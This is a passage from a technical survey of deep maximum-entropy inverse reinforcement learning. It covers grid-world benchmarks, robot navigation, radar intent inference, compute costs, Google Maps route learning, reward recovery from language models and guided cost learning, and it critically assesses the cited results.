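Objectworld is still used. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) runs a 10 × 10 version with four actions. The rewards are linear in the features, so this version doesn't pose the problem the network was meant to solve.

Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026) kept the full size in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used DeepIRL as a baseline. Their reward is −d²/2, where d is the distance in hyperbolic space (a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with radius) between a state's features and one learned point. In tests on grids with 50 objects, repeated 16 times per condition, this reward had a lower expected value difference than DeepIRL both before and after they moved the objects.

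A reward built around one preferred point suits Objectworld, where the best cells are all close to the same two colours. Rusu and colleagues did not try Binaryworld, whose best cells come in 126 patterns.

They also fitted models to the paths of visitors to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles, using the visitor's position and the distances to 13 exhibits as features. The hyperbolic reward has 15 parameters and predicted the paths better than DeepIRL, which has 1,601. The larger model's worse performance is unsurprising given only 18 training paths, and the ranking is tentative because there were only four test paths.

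### A robot at a doorway

*Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kathuria, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applies DeepIRL to a simulated robot that meets a person in a narrow doorway. The grid has 60 × 60 cells of 10 centimetres, the five actions are the same as in Objectworld, and the transitions are deterministic.

The transition model can be this simple because it covers only the robot's own moves. The reward network takes the person's past path, speed and heading as inputs and produces a new reward map as the scene changes, and the robot replans every 0.2 seconds. The planner does not predict how the person will react to the robot. Only the reward can capture patterns in those reactions, so the learned reward mixes what the demonstrators wanted with how people at doorways tend to move.

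Over 13 unseen episodes with five runs each, plain DeepIRL succeeded about 82% of the time, roughly the same as a hand-written rule that backs off when the two block each other. DeepIRL failed when it got stuck in places the demonstrations had not covered. Kathuria and colleagues added artificial demonstrations from nearby starting points and a penalty on abrupt changes in reward between neighbouring cells, and success rose to about 92%, or six or seven more successes in 65 runs.

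### Estimating the transition table from demonstrations

In all these cases the researchers knew the transition model or could safely assume one. Feng, Jiang and Tang (2024) dropped that assumption in *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition*. Their learner eavesdrops on a radar's signals and tries to infer what the radar is optimising. In the simulation, the radar follows a target and avoids a jammer by choosing adjacent frequency channels and a power level. The algorithm first estimates the transition table from the radar's recorded trajectories, then proceeds as in DeepIRL.

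With 1,000 demonstrations of one task, the neural reward reproduced the radar's behaviour, while a linear reward did not converge. When the eavesdropper misread up to 30% of the actions, the expected value difference rose only slightly.

Having too few demonstrations did more damage. Feng and colleagues compared DeepIRL with a maximum likelihood method that differentiates the log-probability of the recorded actions through the planner, and found that the maximum likelihood method did better with fewer than 300 trajectories. They explain that errors in the estimated table affect that method only through planning, whereas they affect DeepIRL through both planning and the propagation of visits.

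This explanation is plausible but incomplete. If the table consists of the plain frequencies in the demonstrations, every trajectory runs to a terminal state, and there is no discounting, the recorded next states match the table exactly and the values cancel as in the previous section. Both methods then have the same gradient if they share an exact soft planner. In the radar study they did not share one. The maximum likelihood planner computes the next state's value as the policy's average Q, which leaves out the entropy that a log-sum-exp includes. Some of the gap may therefore come from the planners.

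The gap also appeared with plenty of data. When the demonstrations mixed three tasks and each method had to sort them by task and learn a reward for each, the maximum likelihood version mispredicted 7% of actions and the DeepIRL version 17%. Feng and colleagues report that the DeepIRL version got stuck in a local optimum.

Transition tables are also hard to estimate from demonstrations. A competent radar rarely makes poor choices, so its trajectories contain little information about where those choices lead, but the planner needs a table entry for every action. The printed algorithm has no rule for actions that never occur in the data.

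The simulated radar planned with a different table, estimated from 10,000 trajectories of random actions. Feng and colleagues distinguish the true dynamics from the radar's estimate and the eavesdropper's estimate, but leave handling mismatches between them to future work. Their learner therefore assumes that the radar planned with the learner's table, so any difference between the two tables can distort the inferred reward.

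## What a neural reward costs compared with a linear one

The training time of maximum entropy IRL is roughly the number of outer updates multiplied by the time each update takes. Each update consists of planning, which here includes propagating the visits, and evaluating the reward and its gradient. Replacing a linear reward with a network leaves the planning unchanged but makes the reward slower to evaluate. It can also change how many updates training takes and how good the final reward is.

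### Counting multiplications

The planner takes a list of rewards as input and works the same way whatever kind of function produced them. Wulfmeier and colleagues point out that linear maximum entropy IRL is a special case of their algorithm, in which the network has a single linear output and no hidden layers.

Each sweep of value iteration multiplies every transition probability by the value of the next state. This takes |A||S|² operations if transitions are dense (any state can follow any other), but only |S||A|b if each action can lead to b states. For example, the road graph in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) has 200 million states, and a road segment typically leads to fewer than ten others. A sweep therefore covers fewer than 2 billion transitions, while a dense table would have 40 quadrillion entries for each action.

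The counts below are for an illustrative example with 1,024 grid states, 5 actions, 64 features per state and 100 sweeps per outer update. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and a single output, for a total of 8,256 weights, excluding biases.

| Part of one outer update | Calculation | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, five successors per state-action pair | 100 × 1,024 × 5 × 5 | 2.6 million |
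| Planning, dense transitions | 100 × 5 × 1,024² | 524 million |
| Linear reward, one evaluation | 1,024 × 64 | 66,000 |
| Network, forward pass | 1,024 × 8,256 | 8.5 million |
| Network, backward pass | 1,024 × 12,416 | 12.7 million |

The backward pass takes more computation than the forward pass because it calculates error signals for the hidden units as well as a gradient for every weight. For a linear reward, the gradient takes only another 66,000 multiplications. If the program first averages the transition probabilities over the policy's actions, propagating the visits for 100 steps adds about half a million multiplications with five successors and 110 million with dense transitions.

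With dense transitions, the network adds about 3% to the computation in an update. With five successors, it takes about seven times as much computation as the planning, so most of the work in an update shifts from planning to the network.

### When planning dominates

With sparse transitions, computation for both the network and the planner grows in proportion to the number of states, so the size of the map does not directly affect which needs more. The network needs about 20,700 multiplications per state for its forward and backward passes, while each planner sweep needs 25 per state. The network therefore needs more computation until the planner runs about 830 sweeps. With a discount factor of 0.99, 459 sweeps are enough to cut the error by a factor of 100, so the network needs more computation in that case.

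However, a large map can require more sweeps. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* notes that standard maximum entropy planning needs at least as many sweeps as the diameter of the graph if the destination can be anywhere. Moving between opposite corners takes 62 moves on a 32 × 32 grid and 1,998 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid. On the larger grid, planning requires more computation than this network does.

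The network's share of the computation also depends on the number of destinations. Each destination is a separate planning problem, but the rewards of all the other states usually stay the same, so one pass through the network serves every trip on the map. In the illustration, planning begins to take more computation than the network at about seven destinations. The taxi study had about 13,000 trips. When the reward depends on a changing scene, as in the doorway experiment, each new scene needs its own network pass.

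The multiplication counts probably overstate the network's share of the running time. Each sweep also computes 5,120 exponentials that the table leaves out, and it cannot start until the previous sweep has finished. The network evaluates all states at once in a few large matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly.

No published study appears to compare the wall-clock time of a linear and a neural reward on the same planner. Wulfmeier and colleagues report no running times. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that training each of its models of taxi routes took about eight hours on a 24-core machine, and that evaluating a model on the training and test data took about 60 hours. These times show how long planning on a road network can take, but they cannot be used to compare the two kinds of reward.

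The Google Maps study compares neural and linear rewards on the same planners, but by the quality of the routes. In its smaller set of metropolitan areas, with maximum entropy planning, the network's best route matched the driver's whole route in 45.4% of driving trips, compared with 45.2% for the linear reward. The network also made the drivers' routes more probable, lowering the average negative log-likelihood from 4.4 to 3.7. But an application that shows users only the best route gains little from the extra computation.

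A linear reward also makes it easier to shrink a road graph. If a segment leads to only one other, a program can merge the two and add their feature vectors. A linear reward gives the merged segment exactly the sum of the two original rewards, but a network generally doesn't, because it is nonlinear. The program could instead run the network on each original segment and add the results, which keeps the smaller graph for planning but doesn't reduce the number of network evaluations.

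### Losing the single peak

With a linear reward, the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck on a lower peak. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give this as the reason why gradient methods can solve the 2008 problem. (They call the objective convex, which is the usual term when the same problem is written as minimising a loss.)

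The causal form's objective is also concave in the weights, even with random transitions. It is the expert's expected reward minus V(s₀), and the first term is linear in the weights. V(s₀) is the highest sum of reward and entropy that any policy achieves. For each fixed policy, that sum is linear in the weights plus a constant, so the maximum over policies is convex. Subtracting it from the linear term leaves a concave function. More than one set of weights can still reach the maximum, since rewards that differ by potential shaping fit equally well.

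For a neural reward, V(s₀) is still a convex function of the list of rewards, but the argument fails because the step from the weights to the rewards is no longer linear. The exact Binaryworld network from the previous section is an example. Its four hidden units have output weights 1, −3, 3 and −1. Moving every unit one place along with its output weight, and the last unit to first place, changes the weights but not the reward. Averaging the weights of the four arrangements this produces makes every output weight zero, so the reward becomes zero everywhere. If the objective were concave, this average would be at least as good as each of the four equally good solutions, but a zero reward is worse.

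Training can stop at a poor reward. In an extreme case, every rectified linear unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero in every state. The reward is then the same everywhere, and the gradient for every weight is zero, even though the learner's visits still differ from the expert's. The local optimum in the radar study was a less obvious failure of this kind. Restarting from several random sets of weights reduces the risk, but ten starts require ten times the computation, including the planning.

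The optimiser also affects training time, because every outer update needs a new plan. The taxi models that took eight hours were trained with L-BFGS-B, which estimates the curvature of the objective from successive gradients and works well on smooth concave problems. DeepIRL used AdaGrad, a form of stochastic gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. No one seems to have published how many more updates a network needs than a linear reward.

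A linear reward does not guarantee a concave objective. Li, Sui and Burdick (2017), in *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the planner's maximum with a smooth approximation and set its sharpness separately from the randomness of the agent's choices. The log-probability of a choice is a Q-value minus a log-sum-exp of Q-values. Both terms are convex in the reward weights, so their difference need not be concave. The soft Bellman equations avoid this problem because the values cancel along a complete route, but the values do not cancel when sharpness and randomness are set separately.

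Li and colleagues therefore run their linear method from several random starts and keep the reward with the highest likelihood. They expect the objective to become nearly convex as their approximation of the maximum gets sharper. This seems too optimistic, because an exact maximum has a kink wherever two actions tie, and the kink makes the negative log-likelihood non-convex.

A convex problem also doesn't always require hand-designed features. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (Qiao and Beling, 2012) formulates IRL with finitely many states as a convex quadratic program without assuming any form for the reward. One way to avoid choosing a form is to give every state its own weight, as Li and colleagues do in a grid world. But then a demonstration in one state gives no direct information about the reward in similar states, whereas features and networks let the learned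 reward generalize across them.

### A guarantee for very wide networks

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, set out to prove that a neural reward can reach the global optimum anyway if the network is wide enough. An overparameterised network has far more weights than it needs to fit the data. Theirs has one hidden layer with m units:

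r(x) = (1/m) Σ bⱼ [θⱼ·x], summing over hidden units j

Here x is a unit vector that describes the state and action, and [·] again means the larger of zero and the number in the brackets. Each bⱼ is a random sign, +1 or −1. The vectors θⱼ also start at random values, and training changes only these vectors.

The proof first approximates the network with a linear function. A hidden unit is on when θⱼ·x is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches during training, the reward is linear in θ, with features determined by the random starting weights. For a fixed policy, the objective is then concave in θ, up to an error that Zhang and colleagues put at order 1/√m. They take the reward at a point where the gradient is zero and pair it with its soft-optimal policy. That reward maximizes the objective for the policy, and the policy minimizes it for the reward, so the pair is a saddle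 point and the reward is a global maximum of the log-likelihood.

The algorithm alternates one step of soft Q-learning with one update to the reward. The upper bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by 256. Training may take far fewer steps than the bound.

The theorem recovers the single peak by treating the network as almost linear. In that regime the hidden units barely change from their random starting values, so the network does not learn its own features, and learning them was the main reason for using a network.

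The scaling of the network raises a further doubt. Because of the factor 1/m, the gradient of the reward has length at most 1/√m. The proof bounds the error of the linear approximation to this gradient by 2/√m, which is larger than the gradient itself. To change a reward by 1, the weights must move a total distance of at least √m, or about 1 per unit, which is about the length of each unit's starting vector. Moving that far could switch many units on or off. As proved, the result therefore seems to establish little about rewards whose size stays fixed as the network gets wider.

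The theorem also depends on three assumptions, and the first two exclude many standard problems:

- Under every policy, the process must settle at a steady rate into a long-run pattern of visits that doesn't depend on where it started, and it must be able to reach every state from every other. A trip that ends at its destination violates this unless a new trip follows.
- The inputs must be spread out enough that few of them lie close to any plane through the origin. A finite grid violates this whenever the input vectors have more dimensions than there are actions.
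- After discounting, the soft value must change less than the Q-function does, on average, when the weights of the Q-network change. Zhang and colleagues take this condition from earlier work and call it strong.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments differ from the setting of their theorem. They trained simulated robots with continuous actions, while the theorem requires a finite set of actions. They trained the policy with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions, and used a reward network with two hidden layers of 64 units. They argue that the theory extends to deeper networks and to soft actor-critic, but they list the network width it requires as a limitation.

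Trained on a single expert trajectory, the policy scored 5,075 on the Half-Cheetah running task (the expert scored 5,098) and 4,920 on the four-legged Ant task (the expert scored 5,926). These are good imitation results, but they cannot show whether the reward training reached a global optimum.

Zhang and colleagues also claim that their method recovers the true reward, but they bound the gap in log-likelihood between the learned reward and the true one. A small gap means that the learned reward predicts the expert's behaviour well, which many different rewards can do. They also assume, much as economists do, that the true reward of one action is already known.

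### Demonstrations and Gaussian processes

A network usually needs more demonstrations as well as more computation. In the illustration, the demonstrations have to determine 64 weights for the linear reward and 8,256 for the network. How much this matters depends on the features. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012) compared a linear reward with a Gaussian process and found that the linear reward needed fewer examples when suitable features were available, but the Gaussian process could work with features that were much less expressive.

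A linear reward can do well even when it cannot express the true reward. Li and colleagues tested their linear reward on an Objectworld grid with only two objects and report accuracy comparable to a leading nonlinear method's. With so few objects, the cells where the two colours interact may have been too rare to make much difference.

On Objectworld, Gaussian process rewards needed fewer demonstrations than DeepIRL, but each query takes more computation as the active set (the reference points whose rewards the program stores) grows. With 64 features, comparing a state with one reference point and adding that point's contribution takes about 65 multiplications. In the illustration, a query to a Gaussian process with 127 reference points would thus take about as much computation as the network's forward pass.

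The program must also invert a matrix with one row and column per reference point, which Osa and colleagues identify as the main reason Gaussian processes need so much computation. The number of multiplications grows with the cube of the number of points, from about 2 million for 127 points to about a billion for 1,024. The program must repeat the inversion whenever training changes the parameters that define similarity.

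The size of the active set is partly a choice. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* takes its reference points from the demonstrated paths, where the examples are most informative, so more demonstrations can mean a larger set. A smaller set saves time but may miss parts of the reward. This omission matters most for rewards like Binaryworld's, where knowing the reward at a reference point helps little in predicting it at similar states.

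*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) stacks Gaussian processes in layers to learn features as a neural network does, and argues that such models can find abstract structure with less data. They are difficult to train for IRL because earlier approximations assume that the outputs are known, whereas in IRL the rewards must be inferred from behaviour.

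## Large problems with known transitions

Sometimes the transition model is already available. A map of the ground around a vehicle shows which cell each move leads to, and a road atlas lists the turns at every junction. The limit on IRL in such problems is how much planning is feasible during training.

### Driving costs from laser scans

*Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) took deep maximum entropy IRL from small grid worlds to a real vehicle. Over a year, 13 people drove a converted golf cart along footpaths and cycle lanes in Milton Keynes, UK. The researchers extracted over 25,000 demonstrations of about 15 metres each from more than 120 km of driving.

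Two laser scanners measured the surroundings, and a program sorted the points into a map 25 metres square with 25-centimetre cells. For each of the 10,000 cells, the network received the mean height of the points, the variance of their heights and a flag for whether any scan had reached the cell. It returned a negative reward for every cell. The planner chose among a small set of moves around the current position. As described, the state includes the cart's position but not its heading, so the transition model is simple partly because it ignores steering.

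The baseline was a hand-designed cost map that the group already used on its vehicles. It treats cells with high variance in height as obstacles and cells without laser data as impassable, and it widens every obstacle by the radius of the cart.

The best network processed the map at two scales in parallel and combined the results. Its average negative log-likelihood for a test path was 65.4, compared with 78.1 for the hand-made map. A 15-metre path crosses roughly 60 cells, so the typical probability of the driver's next move was about 34% under the network and about 27% under the hand-made map. Wulfmeier's group also tested whether each cost map could be used to identify drivable paths, with a threshold strict enough to reject every artificial collision path. The best network wrongly rejected 21% of the paths people had driven, compared with 44% for the hand-made map. But a simpler network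 rejected 47%, and another, which blurred the positions of obstacles, rejected all of them.

These scores probably overstate how well the network would do on unfamiliar streets. The demonstrations overlap, so they add up to about 375 km, three times the distance driven. The researchers split them at random, so many test paths must overlap with training paths.

Tilting one scanner by one degree made flat ground far from the cart appear uneven. The hand-made map then rejected 97% of the driven paths, compared with 53% for the network. People had driven over such ground in the demonstrations, so the network could learn that this pattern of heights was harmless.

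### Starting from a hand-made cost map

The reward gradient is zero in any cell that neither the drivers nor the planner's policy visits, so most of the map gives the network no training signal. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) first trained the network to copy a hand-made cost map, which supplies a target for every cell, and then refined the network with IRL.

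On a version of the data with shorter paths, the negative log-likelihood was 56.4 for the hand-made map, 47.5 for a network trained from random weights and 46.8 for the pretrained one. The benefit was larger in recognising drivable ground, where the pretrained network was almost as cautious as the hand-made map but accepted many more of the paths people had driven. It also corrected some of the map's mistakes. The hand-made rule marked slopes as obstacles because their height changes too much within a cell, but it could treat stairs as drivable because each step is low.

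All the learned maps showed a false band of obstacles that began about 13 metres from the cart. The demonstrations were only about 13 metres long, but the planner's policy sometimes went farther, so training lowered the reward beyond that distance. The learned reward therefore reflects where the researchers cut the recordings as well as what the drivers avoided.

### A road network with 200 million states

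In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Matt Barnes and colleagues at Google applied IRL to the worldwide road network. The decision problem has the same form as in the taxi study, with deterministic turns and an absorbing destination, but it has 200 million states. Rewards are undiscounted and never positive, and forbidden turns have a reward of minus infinity. The training data contained 110 million trips, and the average drive covered 9.7 km and about 100 road segments.

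A learned policy would need different turn probabilities for every destination, so a policy table for all destinations has |S|²|A| entries, while a reward table has |S||A|, one for each state and action. Google can also compute the reward of every segment once, store it, and answer each request for directions with an ordinary shortest-path search. This is the main reason Barnes and colleagues learn a reward, although their users see only routes.

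Training still requires solving a planning problem for each trip. To reduce the number of sweeps, Barnes and colleagues start the soft planner from the total reward of the best route from each segment, which Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm finds with little computation. This starting point is closer to the answer because the soft value adds up the exponentiated rewards of all routes, including the best one. The change made training 16% faster with no loss of accuracy.

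### Soft planning for ten steps

Their main method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), stops the soft planner early. It starts from the same shortest-path values and performs H soft Bellman updates, where H is the horizon. When propagating visits, it follows the resulting stochastic policy for H steps and then takes the single best route to the destination.

Several older methods correspond to particular values of H. An infinite horizon gives maximum entropy IRL. H = 1 gives the junction-by-junction model that the taxi study argued against. With H = 0, the driver always takes the best route, as in maximum margin planning, which raises the reward of the recorded route above that of its closest competitor.

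With a finite horizon, the soft values no longer cancel along a recorded trip. The algorithm therefore starts its simulated visits from every segment of the trip, whereas maximum entropy IRL needs only the first. The algorithm as published also reuses the policy from the last update at each of the H steps. An exact derivative would use the policy from the update corresponding to each step, so the gradient is approximate for horizons between one and infinity.

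With a horizon of 10 steps, the method gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may weigh many alternatives for the next stretch of road and only roughly plan the rest. The accuracy gain is too small to be strong evidence of how drivers think, but the speedup is substantial.

A short horizon also prevents a failure that can occur when the soft planner runs to convergence. Suppose every junction offers three onward roads, each with a reward of −1. Extending the routes by one road triples their number but multiplies the weight of each by e⁻¹, or about 0.37. Their combined weight therefore grows by about 10% with every step, so the partition function, which sums the weights of routes of all lengths, is infinite, and the policy never reaches the destination. The sum is finite only if each road's reward is below −ln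 3, or about −1.10. Barnes and colleagues prove the general version of this condition using the largest eigenvalue of the road graph. In training, their loss jumped suddenly when rewards came close to zero, and they had to choose starting weights, learning rates and stopping rules carefully to control these jumps.

### Fitting the map into memory

A graphics processor works fastest on regular tables, so the program gives every road segment the same number of slots for onward moves. One complicated junction therefore adds empty slots throughout the table. Barnes and colleagues split such junctions into several simpler ones without changing the routes. They also merge each segment that has a single exit into the next segment, although this is exact only for linear rewards. In their test areas, these two steps reduced the number of segments from about 124,000 to 85,000 and the slots per segment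 from about five to three. Training ran 2.7 times as fast, mostly because of the merging, and accuracy stayed at about 45%. A general format for sparse graphs, which stores no empty slots, was 50 times slower in the one city where they profiled it.

"Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps" divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward for each, in parallel. The regions share no parameters, and a reward trained on one region predicted routes less well in others. Training the final worldwide model still took 1.4 GPU-years on Nvidia V100 processors, or about 500 days on a single one.

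Solving for the visits directly with linear algebra, instead of by repeated propagation, was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes but brought no benefit on larger ones. A more sophisticated eigenvalue solver was numerically unstable because values far from the destination are so small that they have to be stored as logarithms.

### Where the accuracy came from

The full reward has 360 million parameters. The neural networks for all regions together have only 144,000 weights, and the linear rewards have 3,900. Nearly all the rest are separate corrections, one for each connection between road segments, with a penalty that keeps most of them near zero. The table gives the share of trips in nine metropolitan areas on which the model's best route exactly matched the driver's.

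| Reward | Maximum entropy, driving | RHIP, driving | RHIP, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 45.2% | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Network | 45.4% | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| One correction per connection | 49.2% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus corrections | 50.1% | 50.3% | 55.6% |

Predicting the fastest route matched 40.3% of driving trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads raised this to 42.7%. With RHIP, replacing the linear reward with a network added 0.7 percentage points, and including the corrections as well added another 4. With the full reward, changing the planner from maximum entropy to RHIP added only 0.2 points (p = 0.051).

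The corrections work well partly because they fix errors in the map data. In Nottingham, the data marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive correction for that road. This correction gives no information about other gates. It is also hard to call a preference, since the features were wrong and what drivers cared about hadn't changed. Used without the network, the corrections also modeled individual choices poorly, with a negative log-likelihood of 26.7 under maximum entropy planning, compared with 3.7 for the network alone.

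Worldwide, the full reward matched 49.6% of driving trips, compared with 42.8% for the hand-tuned baseline, which Barnes and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 15.9%. Their 24.1% improvement for two-wheelers comes from the nine metropolitan areas, because they had no worldwide two-wheeler data. As in the second golf cart study, training started from the hand-made costs, so these gains measure what IRL added to an already useful reward.

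### Text as a deterministic environment

Language models also have a known transition model. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and each action appends a token (a word or part of one) to form the next state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) identifies the reward as the only part of the decision problem without a clear definition.

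Planning is still much harder for language models than for road networks. Many routes pass through the same road segment, so one stored value serves all of them. In text generation, each sequence of tokens leads to a different state, because the state contains the whole sequence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens, and no program can store a value for each. IRL on language models therefore has to avoid planning or replace it with sampling.

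Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, avoided it by scoring whole texts. They used a known toxicity reward to train two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text. They then tried to recover that reward from the models' outputs. Their learned reward was a linear function of a language model's internal representation of a text, and they trained it to rank non-toxic outputs from the tuned model above toxic outputs from the untuned one.

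The recovered rewards correctly classified 84% and 89% of held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic. The researchers also repeated the original training with the recovered reward in place of the true one. For the smaller model, the recovered reward lowered the probability of toxic output from 12.4% to 6.2%, while the true reward had lowered it to 6.7%. For the larger model, the recovered reward lowered it from 23.7% to 22.3%, but this is a weak test because the true reward had only lowered it to 22.2%.

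This probably did not recover the reward actually used in training. The researchers had sorted the training texts into toxic and non-toxic, and an ordinary toxicity classifier trained on the same texts might do equally well. The recovered rewards also agreed with the labels slightly better than the true reward did, whereas a faithful copy would have reproduced the true reward's mistakes. Sixty rounds of training on the smaller model produced sixty different rewards. Eight performed similarly well, but some mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded harmless text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because users can pick the reward that suits them. It is a problem for auditors, who can't tell from a model's outputs which of these rewards shaped its training.

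### Reading rewards from token probabilities

Another approach uses logits, the scores a language model already computes for every possible next token. Exponentiating and normalising logits gives the token probabilities, just as doing the same to soft Q-values gives a soft-optimal policy. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu et al., 2025) proves that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to make example responses more probable, is a special case of a method that learns soft Q-values directly.

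The log-probability of a token is then its reward plus a potential-shaping term, and the intermediate values cancel over a complete response as they do along a road route. For two responses to the same prompt, the difference in total reward therefore equals the difference in log-probability. The log-probabilities don't determine how the total reward is divided among the tokens, because adding a constant to all the logits in one state moves reward between the token chosen there and the one before it without changing any probabilities.

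Different rewards can fit the same data equally well. *LC-ERD* (2026) claims to remove this ambiguity by choosing the smallest reward consistent with the data, but that choice is a convention. Any language model is also soft-optimal for a reward equal to its own log-probabilities. This reward can be found without planning, but it only restates what the model does.

Li and colleagues get a more useful reward by subtracting the log-probabilities of a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning from those of the final model. The difference measures what the second half of training made more likely. It also avoids the bias toward short responses that arises because log-probabilities are never positive. When they changed a correct factor of 1.2 to 2.2 in one arithmetic solution, the wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens hardly changed. They report that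 further training with this reward improved four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on instruction-following tests.

A test by Google DeepMind gives reason for caution about the raw reward. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) measured how well the total reward of a generated text tracked standard measures of its quality. For models with ordinary fine-tuning, the rank correlations were between −0.05 and 0.04. The comparison covered many prompts, so the undetermined value of each prompt may explain part of this failure. When they trained with inverse soft Q-learning, which also ties the values of successive states together, the correlation rose to as much as 0.65 for summaries and 0.43 for translations, but only 0.17 for maths problems, where the score depends almost entirely on the final number.

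To achieve those correlations, the model had to generate some text during training, which was slow. For the largest model in the timing test, an ordinary fine-tuning update took 1.0 seconds and an inverse soft Q-learning update took 1.4 seconds. Generating a batch of text took another 1.8 seconds, so an update with fresh text took about three times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Appending a token to a text takes almost no time, but choosing each token requires another pass through the model, and the passes must run one after another. Training on the fixed examples alone avoided this delay with little loss in task performance, although the resulting texts were less varied.

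*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for each token of a mathematical or programming solution. It trains a policy alongside the reward and uses the policy's solutions to estimate the learner's half of the gradient, despite the computation needed to generate them. Each solution is weighted by its exponentiated reward divided by its probability under the policy. The logarithm of this weight is the reward minus the log-probability, both summed over all the tokens, so the weights can differ enormously. If two solutions differ by 5 in log-weight, one counts about 150 times as much as the other, and a few solutions can dominate a batch.

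Wu and colleagues say the method learns from expert solutions with minimal assumptions. However, the algorithm printed in their paper also checks whether each generated solution is correct, and computes weights only for the wrong ones. They report that the method outperforms other ways of learning rewards for intermediate steps on seven benchmarks, with models of 3 and 4 billion parameters. Each training iteration still has to generate several solutions per problem and update both the policy and the reward model.

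## Guided cost learning on robots with unknown dynamics

The joint angles and speeds of a robot arm vary continuously, so no table can hold a soft value for every state, and the partition function becomes an integral over infinitely many trajectories. Engineers often lack a reliable transition model too, because friction and contact with objects are hard to model. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) addresses both problems by letting the robot attempt the task repeatedly and estimating the partition function from those attempts. Robotics papers usually use costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, but the formulas below use rewards.

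### Estimating the partition function from samples

The estimate uses importance sampling, which draws samples from a convenient distribution and reweights them to represent a different one. Let q(τ) be the probability density of trajectory τ under the robot's current policy, and r(τ) the total reward along it. With N demonstrations τᵢ and M sampled trajectories τⱼ, the log-likelihood is approximately

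L(θ) ≈ (1/N) Σ r(τᵢ) − log [ (1/M) Σ exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) ]

Dividing by q corrects for how often each trajectory comes up. If the policy produces one trajectory twice as often as another, each occurrence counts half as much. The gradient is

∇L ≈ (1/N) Σ ∇r(τᵢ) − Σ (wⱼ/W) ∇r(τⱼ)

where wⱼ = exp(r(τⱼ)) / q(τⱼ) and W is the sum of these weights. It has the same two halves as the exact gradient, but a weighted average over samples replaces the learner's visitation frequencies. The program backpropagates 1/N through every demonstration and −wⱼ/W through every sample.

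Computing the weights seems to require the transition model, since the probability of a trajectory includes the probability of every transition along it. Boularias, Kober and Peters (2011), in *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that these probabilities cancel. Let D(τ) be the product of the transition probabilities along τ. In the 2008 trajectory form, the target distribution is proportional to D(τ) exp(r(τ)). The sampling distribution is D(τ) times the product of the policy's action probabilities. Dividing one by the other gives

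w(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Π π(aₜ|sₜ), multiplying over the steps of τ

The program can compute both the reward and the action probabilities. The transition probabilities still affect the estimate, but only by determining which trajectories occur.

*Guided Cost Learning* leaves D(τ) out of its formula, which is correct when transitions are deterministic. In *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016) add that the analysis stays largely the same when transitions are random, because θ does not affect the transition probabilities.

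However, the estimate then has the same optimistic bias as the 2008 form. In the earlier example with two terminal states, fitting the reward to many weighted samples again gives a gap of 0.81 instead of the correct 1.37. The error is probably small for an arm whose motors respond predictably.

Boularias and colleagues used a linear reward and a fixed sampling policy. In one test, on a 50 × 50 grid where 30% of moves did not go as intended, their method learned a reward close to the true one from 10 demonstrations and 10 random trajectories. Maximum entropy IRL with an estimated transition table did much worse, with an average reward of about zero, which they attribute to the inaccurate table.

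### When the samples miss good trajectories

Suppose that 1% of a policy's trajectories have a reward of 10, the rest have a reward of 0, and all are equally probable under the policy. The true average of exp(r) is about 221. A batch of 50 samples misses the good trajectories about 60% of the time, and the estimate is then 1. If the batch contains exactly one good trajectory, the estimate is about 441. The estimator is correct on average, but no single batch produces an estimate close to 221.

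A missed trajectory also contributes nothing to the learner's half of the gradient, so the update does not directly lower its reward. In the worst case, a batch contains nothing similar to the demonstrations. The network can then raise the demonstrations' reward without raising the estimated partition function, and the objective has no upper limit. Finn and colleagues found that this happened often. They therefore add each batch of demonstrations to the samples, so that raising a demonstration's reward also raises the partition function. The weights for these trajectories depend on the demonstrator's density, which is unknown, so they approximate it with a single Gaussian fitted to the demonstrations.

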